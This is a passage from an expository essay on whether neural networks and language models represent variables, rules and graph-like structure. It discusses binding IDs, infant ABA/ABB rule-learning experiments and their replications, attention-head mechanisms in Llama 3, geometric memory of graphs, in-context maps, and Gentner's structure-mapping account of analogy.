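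Zhang and colleagues tested the models in August 2025 without step-by-step reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Those models can reason before they answer, which lets them go through the objects one by one.

### Is an index a variable?

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) explains that a variable in a computer works as an address that points to where its value is stored in memory. Binding IDs resemble addresses in three ways. An ID works regardless of which name and country carry it, it can also be transferred from a task about fruit to one about capitals, and swapping two IDs has the same effect as swapping two addresses would.

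But an ID that marks Mary and John as belonging together does not specify who loves whom. The experiments of Feng and Steinhardt and of Gur-Arieh and colleagues could not reveal this problem, because each role had its own kind of filler, such as people or countries. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's $R(a,b)$, any person must be able to fill either role. The grid comes closer to this because it distinguishes two cities that have different relations to the same person, and so does the edit that made the lawyer, instead of the doctor, clever.

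Unlike addresses, IDs are also inexact. Feng and Steinhardt found that a mixture of two IDs often works as an ID, but that a model cannot tell two very similar IDs apart, and its accuracy falls to about 50%, or chance. A defender of variables can reply that a symbolic system with a poor memory would also lose track in the middle of a long list.

The reply is less convincing for the errors with pictures. The rule "fetch the colour at this location" does not involve the other objects, so it should work equally well whether or not they share a colour with the target. In Qwen2-VL-7B it did not, which suggests that the network only approximates the rule. However, people who glance quickly at a picture mix up colours and shapes in much the same way, so if such errors rule out variables in the network, they also rule them out in human vision at a quick glance.

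## Rules over variables

A binding ID can point to an item in memory regardless of what the item is. A rule over variables also relates the contents of different positions. In the ABA pattern, such as "lamp fork lamp" or "moss kite moss", the third word is the same as the first. In the ABB pattern, such as "lamp fork fork", the third word is the same as the second. If $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are the three words in order, the rule for ABA is $Z = X$ and the rule for ABB is $Z = Y$. Neither rule mentions a particular word, so a learner that has the rule can apply it to words it has never seen.

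### Babies and new syllables

In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old babies can learn these rules. Each baby heard two minutes of three-syllable sequences in one pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li". The researchers then played sequences of new syllables, some in the same pattern ("wo fe wo") and some in the other ("wo fe fe"), and measured how long the baby attended to each. Of the 16 babies, 15 attended longer to the unfamiliar pattern. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) put the average difference at 40%.

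The new syllables are essential to the test. A learner that only tracks which syllable follows which may notice that "ti" often comes after "ga", but it has never heard "wo" or "fe", so "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe" are equally unfamiliar to it.

Two more experiments tested simpler explanations. Some of the first sequences went from a voiced consonant to an unvoiced one and back, as in "ga ti ga", and the babies might have learned that sequence of sounds instead. When the researchers used syllables that removed this clue, 15 of 16 babies again attended longer to the unfamiliar pattern. The babies might also have noticed only that ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA does not. So the researchers compared ABB with AAB, both of which contain one, and all 16 babies attended longer to the unfamiliar pattern.

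### Why a simple network failed

Marcus and colleagues also trained a simple recurrent network, which feeds its previous internal state back in as memory, to predict the next syllable. It learned the training sequences but could not tell the two patterns apart when they were made of new syllables. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) explains that this happened because training never changed the weights for syllables the network had not seen. The same problem occurs in Marcus's example of a network that copies binary numbers but has only seen 0 as the last digit.

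*Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) turned this sort of argument into a proof. It uses a change that makes no difference to the learner but breaks the rule. For the babies' task, suppose a network has a separate input unit for each syllable in each of the three places. Swapping the units for "wo" and "fe" in the third place only turns "wo fe wo" into "wo fe fe", but it leaves the training data the same because neither syllable occurred in training. If the starting weights are random, the network is as likely to end up with one arrangement as with the other, so on average it must treat the two sequences alike, even if it has hidden layers.

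The proof need not apply if each syllable has the same vector in every position. Swapping "wo" and "fe" in the third position would then break the match with "wo" in the first, so the swap makes a difference to the network. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) reports that networks learned several tasks about sameness, including ones modelled on the babies' task, when each item had a random or pretrained vector. A network pretrained to judge whether two things are the same could also judge whether two pairs stand in the same relation, without training on the second task.

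### Earlier networks that learned the patterns

Modellers began to respond to Marcus almost at once. Alhama and Zuidema (2019) discuss ten networks that appeared to reproduce the babies' behaviour in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, and find a weakness in nearly all of them.

Seidenberg and Elman argued that babies come to the experiment with experience of language, whereas the original network had none. They first trained a recurrent network on 120 syllables to report whether each syllable was the same as the one before. Then they trained it to tell ABA from ABB, with target outputs of 0 for ABA and 1 for ABB. On new syllables, it produced 0.004 and 0.008 for two ABA sequences, and 0.853 and 0.622 for two ABB sequences. But this network saw both patterns in training and received feedback, while each baby heard one pattern and received none. Marcus objected that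 the feedback itself followed a symbolic rule ("if $X = Y$ then 1, else 0"). Alhama and Zuidema reply that using a rule to generate feedback does not put symbols into the network, but they still ask where a baby would get such feedback.

Negishi changed how the network represents syllables, encoding vowel height and the place where the mouth forms the consonant as continuous numbers instead of on/off units. The network then made larger errors on the unfamiliar pattern. Marcus replied that a single unit that can take any value already works like a variable. Altmann and Dienes let their network keep learning during the test, with some of its weights frozen. According to Marcus, that network's strongest prediction switched back and forth between the two patterns.

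Dominey and Ramus built one model with a component that compares each syllable with the last five and one without it. Only the model with the component matched the babies' behavior. This agrees with Marcus's view that a mechanism for comparison is necessary, but it does not rule out that training could produce one.

Alhama and Zuidema also point out that most of these networks only had to respond differently to the two patterns. Both networks and babies can do that without having learned $Z = X$.

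### Do babies learn the rule at all?

Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, repeated the 1999 study with its original syllables and Dutch babies, and found no effect. Visser and colleagues then ran a much larger study in 30 laboratories and analysed data from 650 babies aged 5 to 12 months. The babies attended equally to the two patterns. The confidence interval included a difference of at most about 3% in favour of the unfamiliar pattern, compared with 40% in the 1999 study. The effect was not distinguishable from zero in 30 of the 31 samples, and neither age nor the method of measuring attention made a difference.

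Visser and colleagues used natural speech and sounds common to many languages, whereas the original study used synthesised English sounds. Only 19 of their babies matched the original in age, language and method, so the study provides little evidence about that exact set-up. Babies who paid equal attention to both kinds of sequence may also have recognised the pattern without preferring either kind. Even so, the 1999 result is no longer good evidence that babies learn rules over variables. Adults do extend such patterns to new items, as *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* notes, so networks still have a human ability to match.

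### Three kinds of attention head

Yang, Campbell and colleagues looked for variables inside Llama 3 70B, a large open model from Meta, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). Each prompt used random English tokens to give two complete examples of a pattern and the first two words of a third, such as "lamp fork lamp", "moss kite moss" and "drum coin". The model had to supply the last word, here "drum". Llama 3 got 95% right, compared with 50% for choosing at random between the last two words.

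The model had seen all these tokens in training, whereas "wo" and "fe" were new to the babies. But it had almost certainly never seen them in these combinations, and an association between "drum" and "coin" would not help anyway. The correct word after "drum coin" is "drum" under ABA and "coin" under ABB, so the model has to infer the rule from the other examples.

Yang and colleagues propose that the model does this in three stages. In the early layers, what they call symbol abstraction heads work at the third word of each complete example. Such a head compares the third word with the two before it, and its output is approximately

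$$a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the attention weights on the first and second words and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the values it collects from them. If the values held the words themselves, the output at the end of "lamp fork lamp" would be "lamp". In the proposal they hold only each word's position within its example. The third word matches the first, so $a_1$ is close to 1 and the output is close to $v_1$, which means "same as the first word". "Moss kite moss" gives the same output although it contains different words. The output therefore works as the variable A, and in an ABB example it would be close to $v_2$, the variable B. The Abstractor, a network that researchers designed for learning relations, has this separation built in.

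In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the end of the prompt, where the model must produce its answer. They attend to the ends of the earlier examples, where A appears both times, and predict that A comes next. An ordinary induction head does the same with words, as in the "Aunt Sally" example.

The model now has the variable but not the word. In the late layers, retrieval heads find the word that fills A in the unfinished example, "drum", and copy it to the output. Programmers call this step dereferencing, which means following an address to the value stored there.

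### One word in two roles

To test for variables, Yang and colleagues needed prompts that separate a word from its role. They used pairs like this one:

| | First example | Second example | To complete | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 (ABA) | lamp fork lamp | moss kite moss | drum coin | drum |
| Prompt 2 (ABB) | fork lamp lamp | kite moss moss | coin drum | drum |

Both prompts end their examples with "lamp" and "moss", and both have the answer "drum". But "lamp" fills A in the first prompt and B in the second. The researchers copied the vectors at "lamp" and "moss" from the second prompt into the run on the first. If these vectors carry only the words, nothing should change. If they carry the variable B, the model should complete "drum coin" with its second word, "coin", which isn't the right answer to either prompt.

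The measure was how far the patch moved the model's scores from "drum" towards "coin". If $f$ is the score of a word before patching and $f'$ the score afterwards, the effect is

$$s = \big(f'(\text{coin}) - f'(\text{drum})\big) - \big(f(\text{coin}) - f(\text{drum})\big)$$

Suppose "coin" goes from 5 to 8 and "drum" from 9 to 6. Then $s = 2 - (-4) = 6$.

Patching had this effect in the early layers at the ends of the examples, where the symbol abstraction heads should be, and in the middle layers at the end of the prompt, where the symbolic induction heads should be. To test for the retrieval heads, the researchers used two ABA prompts that differed only in the order of the last two words, so a patch would change the answer if it carried the word but not if it carried the variable. Patching changed the answer in the late layers. In each case, a fairly small number of heads produced most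 of the effect.

This is strong evidence for a signal that does not depend on the word, because copying a word could not explain the answer the patch produces. The attention patterns are also consistent with such a signal. In the ten strongest symbol abstraction heads, the third word attended mostly to the first word in ABA examples and to the second word in ABB examples, and this pattern was sharper in the second example than in the first. The symbolic induction heads attended to the ends of the examples, and the retrieval heads attended to the word that was the right answer.

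Yang and colleagues also compared the heads' outputs across prompts. The first two kinds of head produced similar outputs mainly when those outputs represented the same variable, while retrieval heads did so mainly when they represented the same word. But outputs of the first two kinds were also somewhat more similar when the word was the same, so the variables are not fully abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why a language model's reasoning sometimes depends on the content of the problem.

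Finally, the researchers disabled heads one after another, starting with the strongest. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero for each of the three kinds. When they instead disabled the weakest heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of them to get the same result. The model evidently needs the strong heads, but the comparison does not show that it needs them specifically for rules.

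### Variable or instruction?

Across all heads, scores for symbolic induction correlated only weakly (0.13) with scores for ordinary induction, but strongly (0.82) with scores for producing function vectors, which trigger a task. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) treats symbolic induction heads as function-vector heads under another name.

Yang and colleagues conclude that function vectors can carry out symbolic computation, but the correlation can also be read another way. In a three-word pattern, A is always the first word and B always the second, so "the next variable is A" and "repeat the first word" give the same answer. Patching cannot distinguish a variable from a positional instruction like this. A better test would use patterns in which a variable changes position from one example to the next.

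In later work, Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families. They found similar mechanisms in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, but not in the older GPT-2, which also did poorly on the task. The models processed analogies between words and between strings of letters in three similar stages, though sometimes with different attention heads. A model may therefore have several similarly structured mechanisms rather than one for every rule.

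### What makes a network learn a variable

Llama 3 was trained on a vast mixture of text, so it is hard to say what caused these heads to form. Melody Zixuan Li and Taylor Webb, who also worked with Yang, trained much smaller networks from scratch in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* Each prompt had one complete example and the first two tokens of another. Their standard network was a transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2, with about 90 million weights.

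The model developed three symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds. To apply the rule, it stored the last two tokens in separate parts of its vector according to their roles, and later layers rearranged these parts differently for ABA and ABB. Li and Webb detected this change by training a probe on ABA prompts, where the token in role A is always the right answer, and testing it on ABB prompts, where that token is always wrong. The probe still picked out the token in role A in the first five layers, but it picked out the right answer from the eighth layer on.

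Their main measure was the flip rate. They averaged the vectors at the third token of the example over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts with the same tokens, which gave a vector $e_A$ for one role and $e_B$ for the other. Then they took a new ABA prompt and changed the vector $z$ at its third token, in every layer at once, to

$$z - e_A + e_B$$

The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the opposite rule's answer. The tokens in the prompt do not change, so a network that relies on them should keep its answer.

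| Less varied training | Flip rate | More varied training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 different prompts | near 0% | 100,000 different prompts | 100% |
| 50 different tokens | 0% | 500 or more different tokens | near 100% |
| 2 patterns, with 100 tokens | 5% | 10 patterns, with 100 tokens | 95% |
| Every token tied to one role | near 0% | No token tied to a role | 98% |

The experiments differ in other settings, so only numbers in the same row can be compared. The ten patterns were each five tokens long, such as ABABA and ABCBA.

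The network trained on 200 prompts memorised them and failed on new ones, so it had learned no general solution that the swap could reveal. The networks in the last row answered new prompts almost perfectly, however many tokens were tied to roles. When "lamp" only ever fills A, seeing it in third place is enough to know that the pattern is ABA. Li and Webb tested for this shortcut by reversing the roles, so that tokens that had always filled A now filled B. The networks with 100 tokens and fixed roles failed this test. Networks with a large vocabulary passed even when every token had a fixed role in training, perhaps because learning to compare two tokens is easier than learning the roles of thousands.

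Longer training also raised the flip rate. In networks with 50 or 100 tokens, the rate was low when accuracy first reached 95% but rose sharply much later. A much smaller transformer, with about half a million weights, took longer to learn the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb think it had too little capacity for the shortcut. Correct answers can thus come from different mechanisms at different points in training, and accuracy tests would not detect the change.

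### Does the architecture matter?

Transformers have several features that look useful for handling variables, and Li and Webb removed them one at a time. One version used different weights for each position in the layers that process each token separately. Another used the same vector as query, key and value. Both had flip rates of 100%, like the standard transformer. A third version replaced the multiplication of queries and keys with a small learned network, and its flip rate averaged about 90%.

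They then trained a plain network without attention that received all the token vectors at once. It reached 100% in all five runs and lost accuracy on reversed roles under the same conditions as the transformer. It needed roughly 40,000 training steps to learn the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. So attention speeds up learning here but is not necessary, and the variety of the data matters more.

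That conclusion is limited because even the plain network gave each token the same starting vector in every position. The 2016 proof concerns networks that do not share vectors across positions in this way, and Li and Webb did not test one. Their test prompts also used the same vocabulary as the training prompts, so the results show that the networks can handle new combinations of familiar tokens, which is an easier task than the one Marcus gave his network.

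The same factors affected binding. In a second task, the network read two pairs and a question, all written in arbitrary tokens. In words, an example would be "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", with the answer "tall". The swap replaced the binding ID of one pair with that of the other. The flip rate was 100% when no token was tied to being a person or a property, and 44% when every token was tied to one of these roles. It was 23% with only five tokens, but at or near 100% with all larger vocabularies. A transformer and a plain network both reached 100%. Li and Webb estimated the IDs from half of the names and tested them on the other half, so the IDs did not depend on particular names.

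A high flip rate is weaker evidence of variables than it may seem. With two patterns, the vector at the third token could record which one is in force, and changing that record would change every answer even if the network had no variable that anything can fill. Li and Webb leave open how the plain network carries out the rule. They suspect that the two missing kinds of head need a greater variety of rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they have not tested this.

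ABA, ABB and the ten longer patterns all involve only sameness. Attention is well suited to detecting sameness because a head can give a high score to two tokens with similar vectors. A rule such as "the third number is larger than the first" also has variables, but similarity alone is not enough to tell whether a sequence follows it. Yang and colleagues think the same kind of head might also represent other relations. The analogies in their later tests involve other relations, and the models handled them in similar stages.

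## Graph-like maps: does a network store how facts connect?

A rule such as ABA relates three words, but separate facts can also combine into a larger structure. If a metro line runs from Airport to Bridge, from Bridge to Castle and from Castle to Docks, then Airport and Docks are three stops apart, although no single fact mentions both. A network could learn the next stop from every station without storing anything like a map of the line.

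Mathematicians call such a structure a graph. It consists of nodes (here the stations) and edges, which join pairs of nodes. The distance between two nodes is the smallest number of edges on a route between them. In a graph-like representation, the distance between two vectors reflects the distance between their nodes, even if those nodes never appeared together in training. Hinton's 1986 family-tree network came close to this, since its units encoded each person's generation and branch of the family, but it covered only 24 people.

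### A lookup table or a map

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) contrast two ways of storing a graph. In both, the network takes a node $u$ as input and gives every node $v$ a score $f(u)[v]$, which should be high when $v$ is a neighbour of $u$. The embedding of $u$ is $\Phi(u)$.

In associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary vectors at right angles to one another, and a weight matrix $W$ stores the set of edges $E$ like a lookup table:

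$$f(u)[v]=\Phi(u)^{\top}W\,\Phi(v),\qquad W=\sum_{(a,b)\in E}\Phi(a)\,\Phi(b)^{\top}$$

If the embeddings have length one, $\Phi(u)^{\top}\Phi(a)$ is 1 when $a$ is $u$ and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore 1 for a neighbour and 0 for any other node. On the metro line, from Airport, Bridge scores 1, and Castle and Docks both score 0, although Castle is nearer.

In geometric memory there is no table, and the score depends only on how the two embeddings lie relative to each other:

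$$f(u)[v]=\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$$

Training then has to arrange the embeddings so that neighbours get high scores, and the arrangement can also reflect longer distances.

### Recovering the order of a line

The metro line, written A–B–C–D, is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose each station gets one number $x$, and neighbours should have similar numbers. That means making this sum small:

$$\sum_{(u,v)\in E}(x_u-x_v)^2$$

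Putting all the stations at the same point would make the sum zero, so the four numbers must also add up to 0 and their squares to 1. The best solution is an eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each edge:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&2&-1&0\\0&-1&2&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, so that $Lx=\lambda x$, and here $\lambda$ equals the sum above. The first eigenvector puts all the stations at the same point. The second is about (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65), with $\lambda = 0.59$. We can check this with the top row of $L$, which gives 0.65 − 0.27 = 0.38, or 0.59 × 0.65.

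Sorting the numbers from high to low gives the order A, B, C, D. A and D are furthest apart, even though the calculation used only neighbouring pairs. Swapping the positions of B and C would raise the sum from 0.59 to 2.00.

If these numbers serve as embeddings, A's scores are 0.18 with B, −0.18 with C and −0.43 with D, which is the right order. But B scores lower with C (−0.07) than with A, although both are its neighbours. One number per station is enough to recover the order but not to recall the edges exactly. Noroozizadeh and colleagues likewise describe retrieval from geometric memory as approximate and from a lookup table as precise.

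### The path-star task

To find out which kind of memory networks use, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained them on a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node. The networks memorised the edges as pairs of nodes. For 75% of the paths, they also practised writing out the route from the centre when given the path's last node. The researchers then tested them on the remaining paths, whose edges the networks had seen only one at a time.

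The first step out of the centre is the hard one. After that, the network only needs to keep moving to the next node. If the network stores the edges as a lookup table, it has to find the first step by tracing the path backwards from its end, edge by edge, without writing down the intermediate steps. This should be very hard to learn, because a network that traces most of the path correctly scores no better than one that traces none of it correctly.

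On graphs of up to about 50,000 nodes, a 12-layer transformer still chose the right first step on unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy. With 10,000 paths, guessing would succeed once in 10,000 tries. Accuracy was below 100% on some graphs but far above chance on all of them. Training the network to predict only the first step also worked, and Mamba, a type of network without attention heads, learned the task too.

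The embeddings suggest how the network finds the first step. The vector for the last node of a path was closer to the first node of the same path than to the first nodes of other paths. If all the nodes of a path lie close together, the network can find the first step with a single comparison. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings at random values, which prevents such clusters there, the transformer still failed after 50,000 passes through the training data. Clusters might have formed in a later layer, but evidently did not.

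The graph also had to be stored in the network's weights. Transformers given a new path-star graph in each prompt stayed at chance, even when the graph had only two paths of five nodes.

On large graphs, the networks needed to see every edge in both directions. Language models trained to produce B after A often cannot produce A after B, a failure known as the reversal curse. A transformer trained only on edges leading away from the centre struggled to produce routes in either direction. One trained only on edges leading towards the centre could produce routes back to the centre on smaller graphs, but could not produce routes outwards. In small graphs, a map formed even when the network saw edges in only one direction, so reversed edges may help the network use a map more than form one.

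### Why does a map form?

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four possible explanations, and none of them held up.

- **The task requires it.** Practice at finding routes might force the network to build a map. But the clusters also formed in networks trained only on single edges, though they were weaker in the transformer. After brief further training on the first step, such a network reached high accuracy on unseen paths, then quickly lost it again.
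- **A table does not fit.** Small networks with frozen random embeddings memorised every edge of several small graphs, so they had room for a table. Maps also formed in networks with far more dimensions than nodes, and without the usual penalties on large weights.
- **A map is easier to find.** In wide networks, training found the table in two steps and took 100 or more to form a map.
- **A map takes less space.** A path-star graph has about as many edges as nodes, so a table of its edges is short. By the researchers' formulas, and ignoring constant factors, a graph with 10,000 paths of length 6 needs roughly 16 bits per node for a table and 34 for a compact map.

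They allow that a subtler measure of simplicity might still explain the preference.

They also have a partial explanation for a network that consists only of embeddings and cannot hold a table. If the rows of the matrix $V$ are the embeddings, each training step changes them by

$$\Delta V=\eta\,C\,V,\qquad C=(D^{-1}A-P)+(D^{-1}A-P)^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $D^{-1}A$ contains the true probability of each neighbour and $P$ the network's predictions. At the start, $C$ is roughly a Laplacian with its sign reversed. Arrangements that put neighbours far apart therefore shrink fastest, and smooth ones, such as the order of the metro line, shrink slowest. As the predictions change, the entries of $C$ that act on the smooth arrangements reach zero, and those arrangements stop shrinking. In a ring, only two dimensions survived out of the 100 available.

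Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed this in experiments but proved only part of it. The proof cannot explain why deeper networks, which can hold a table, end up with a map. They found transformers' maps less tidy and suspect that some associative memory is mixed in.

### Vectors that contain the answers

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) proved that learned embeddings can store facts in short vectors. The facts link $N$ subjects, such as people, to their values for $R$ relations, such as birthplace and occupation. If the embeddings are fixed random vectors, the number of other weights has to grow with the number of facts, $N \times R$. If the embeddings are learned, vectors of $6R\log N+1$ entries are enough, along with a small network that processes each vector. For the same relations, storing facts about a million people takes vectors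 only about twice as long as storing facts about a thousand.

The rest of the network needs fewer weights, but the total stays about the same because every person still needs a vector. Each vector contains that person's answers for all the relations, one after another, and the small network only selects the answer for the relation in the question.

Trained networks found similar solutions. A one-layer transformer memorised 16 random relations among 4,096 subjects with learned vectors of 128 entries, whereas frozen random vectors needed 512. Ravfogel and colleagues then replaced all the facts with new random ones and calculated embeddings to match. The rest of the network got a substantial share of the new facts right without further training, so it had learned to select answers rather than store them. When the vectors were too short, 78–84% of the wrong answers were correct for the same subject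 under a different relation, such as an occupation in place of a birthplace, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

In pretrained language models, probes could predict a subject's attributes from the vectors at its name, much as linear maps could read out capital cities. On Wikipedia facts that each model answered correctly, the probes' top prediction at the best layer was right 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer. This evidence is only correlational.

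These vectors are geometric in a narrower sense than a map, because each one contains only the subject's direct neighbours. For questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a network needs extra capacity to answer in one go. In their constructions, either the rest of the network grows with the number of facts, or each vector needs room for $R^k$ answers, where $R$ is the number of relations and $k$ is the number of steps. With ten relations and three steps, that is 1,000 answers. If the network writes down each intermediate answer, each vector needs room for only ten. The path-star graph probably doesn't need the extra capacity because each node only needs to record which path it is on, a pattern that random facts lack.

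### Perfect recall without a map

Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty came to a different conclusion in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026). They trained small eight-layer transformers to name a neighbour of each node in graphs of 60 nodes, and accuracy was above 99.9% on every graph. They then ranked the pairs of nodes by distance in the graph and by distance between their vectors in the last layer. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree, and 0 means they are unrelated.

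| Graph | Main experiment | All edges in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Ring | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Random graph with three neighbours per node | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Small-world graph | 0.63 | 0.66 |

A small-world graph is made by connecting each node in a ring to its four nearest nodes, then moving some of the edges to random places. Its edges ran in both directions in both experiments, while the other graphs in the main experiment had one-way edges. Neither longer vectors nor a different architecture helped with the chain or the ring.

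Reddy and colleagues conclude that a network can memorise a graph without forming a map of it. They suggest that a map forms when the graph and the task leave few nodes interchangeable. If nodes can be swapped without affecting the training objective, many arrangements of the vectors work equally well.

Strict interchangeability does not fit Reddy and colleagues' results well. The correlation was only 0.04 in a one-way chain, where every node has a unique position, but 0.56 in the ring from which the small-world graph is built, where all the nodes are interchangeable. They therefore also appeal to a looser kind of interchangeability that depends on the task, and point out that the small-world graph has more possible next nodes and more overlap between neighbourhoods.

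### Can both results be right?

The training objective does not obviously explain the disagreement. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found maps after training on edges alone, which is close to how Reddy and colleagues trained their networks. When Reddy and colleagues trained on eight-node walks instead, the correlation was 0.02 for the chain and 0.52 for the small-world graph.

Edge direction explains a little of the low correlation. In a one-way ring of 60 nodes, going from one node to the next takes one step and going back takes 59, but the distance between two vectors is the same in both directions. A one-way ring is therefore a poor test of whether a network stores a map. Two-way edges remove this problem, but they raised the correlation only to 0.15.

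How geometry is measured probably matters more. Noroozizadeh and colleagues sometimes saw a zigzag, in which neighbours are far apart and nodes two steps apart are close together. They count this as geometric, since the embeddings still encode the graph. The zigzag also lets a network with several layers correct for a node's naturally high score with itself, which is a mistake when the question asks for a neighbour.

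For the metro line, the last eigenvector of the Laplacian is about (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27), a zigzag that puts A and C on one side and B and D on the other. Distances along the second eigenvector have a rank correlation of 0.95 with distances on the line, compared with −0.76 for distances along the zigzag. If the embeddings contain both eigenvectors in equal measure, the correlation is 0.22, although one direction in the embeddings still gives the exact order of the stations.

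Something like this could have happened in the two-way chain and ring. A last-layer vector has to predict the node's neighbours, so nodes that share neighbours should end up with similar vectors. In a two-way chain, B and D share the neighbour C, but the adjacent nodes B and C share none. In a small-world graph, adjacent nodes often share neighbours, so nearby nodes would have similar vectors. This would also explain why the ring with four neighbours per node scored 0.56 and the plain ring 0.15, though both are equally symmetrical. Looking for the nodes' order along single directions in Reddy and colleagues' vectors would test this.

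A zigzag cannot easily explain the one-way chain, where no two nodes share a next node. That network may have stored a table instead of a map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues got either kind of memory from the same small ring by changing the settings. With large random starting embeddings and a low learning rate, the network stored a table, and with a higher learning rate it formed a map. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore such choices. Their results are good evidence that perfect recall does not guarantee a map that preserves distances, but weaker evidence that particular graphs prevent one.

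### Maps built from the prompt

A prompt can also give a language model a graph it has not seen before. In 2025, Park and colleagues introduced a test in which they assigned common words arbitrarily to the cells of a grid and gave the model a random walk, a sequence in which each word is a neighbour of the previous one on the grid. As the walk got longer, the model's vectors for the words came to reflect their positions on the grid, although those positions were unrelated to the words' usual meanings.

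In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated the result with four open models, OLMo 2 13B and three from Google's Gemma 3 family. One of their measures, the Dirichlet energy, is the sum of squared distances between neighbours, divided by the same sum over all pairs. The metro-line calculation made this quantity small. The correct order of the stations has an energy of 0.15, and swapping B and C raises it to 0.50. In the models, the energy generally fell as the walk got longer, though in some cases the map formed early and then got worse.

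Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 27B's predictions on walks through a grid of 36 words. Early in the walk, the model gave neighbours and non-neighbours similar scores. After a long walk, it gave neighbours clearly higher scores, even in five-word test walks that had not occurred before. Including the test walk earlier in the prompt made almost no difference, so the model was not just copying whole sequences. But most of the single steps had probably occurred already, and a model could predict those from a list of each word's neighbours, without a map.

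### Having a map and using it

Lepori and colleagues asked whether models can use the map for anything else. The model reliably chose a valid next word when it continued a walk directly, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the walk was in the user's message and it had to answer in its own reply, even though only a few formatting tokens separated the two. The vectors reflected the grid equally well in both cases, and longer walks did not solve the problem.

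Their harder task adds a rule. After the walk, the model sees up to ten pairs of words that follow a rule, such as "move two cells down", and has to apply the rule to a new word. The walk never moves two cells in one step, so a list of neighbours is not enough on its own. The open models got about 40% right on a grid of 16 words and struggled with the other layouts and rules. For one-cell rules on a grid, guessing at random among the words that had appeared next to the given word would score about 30%.

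When Lepori and colleagues wrote each word's coordinates into the prompt, accuracy was typically much higher, and some models got more than 75% right on the smaller grid. Working out the rule was therefore not the main obstacle. The words' vectors reflected the grid less well in the example pairs than in the walk, which suggests that the models did not carry the map over to the part of the prompt where they needed it. Leading commercial models that reason in words before answering had limited success on this task.

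Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, improved the results by giving the model up to 32 worked examples before the test question, each with its own walk, pairs of words and answer. The words were names of fruit, and every example placed them differently on the grid, so the model could not copy an answer. Accuracy on a rule that moved two cells to the right rose in three Qwen3 models on all five graphs tested, and the improvement held for nine models from seven families. Examples from graphs of a different shape helped too, so part of the gain probably came from learning a general way to do the task.

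To find out what had changed inside the models, Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe to place each word at a point, usually in two dimensions, so that neighbours on the grid were close together. The probe predicted neighbours about equally well with and without worked examples, so the examples had not improved the map. But they had changed which directions in the models' vectors encoded it, and a probe trained on vectors from prompts with worked examples failed on vectors from prompts without them.

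They then removed the grid information from the vectors and compared the damage with that from removing random directions. The difference was larger when the prompt contained worked examples, which suggests that the model relied more on the map in that case. But random directions mostly contain nothing useful, so the comparison does not show that the map matters more than other information the task needs. It also does not show that moving the map caused the improvement, since the worked examples could have caused both.

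## Analogy as a mapping between structures

The metro line from Airport to Docks has the same structure as four houses in a row. If we match each station to the house in the same position, neighbouring stations correspond to neighbouring houses, although a station has little in common with a house. An analogy is a mapping of this kind, usually one that has to preserve several relations at once.

### Gentner's definition

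The most influential account of analogy is the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, calls the familiar situation the base and the situation it helps to explain the target. Her main example is Rutherford's comparison of the atom (the target) to the solar system (the base). The analogy pairs the sun with the nucleus and a planet with an electron, and then carries knowledge across by three rules:

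- Features stay behind. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow.
- Relations carry over. A planet revolves around the sun, so an electron revolves around the nucleus.
- Connected relations take priority over isolated ones. The sun is both heavier and hotter than a planet, but only "heavier than" carries over, because it forms a system with attraction and revolution. If the planet were heavier, the sun would revolve around it, whereas their temperatures make no difference to the orbit.

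Gentner calls the last rule the systematicity principle, which is unrelated to Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity. The theory also requires each thing to correspond to only one other thing. Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate this with "Fido chased Fluffy" and "Fluffy chased Squeaky". Fido corresponds to Fluffy in the second sentence because both chase, and Fluffy in the first sentence corresponds to Squeaky because both run away. Fluffy in the first sentence therefore cannot also correspond to Fluffy in the second, which would be an object match.

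The theory separates analogy from other comparisons by what the two sides share:

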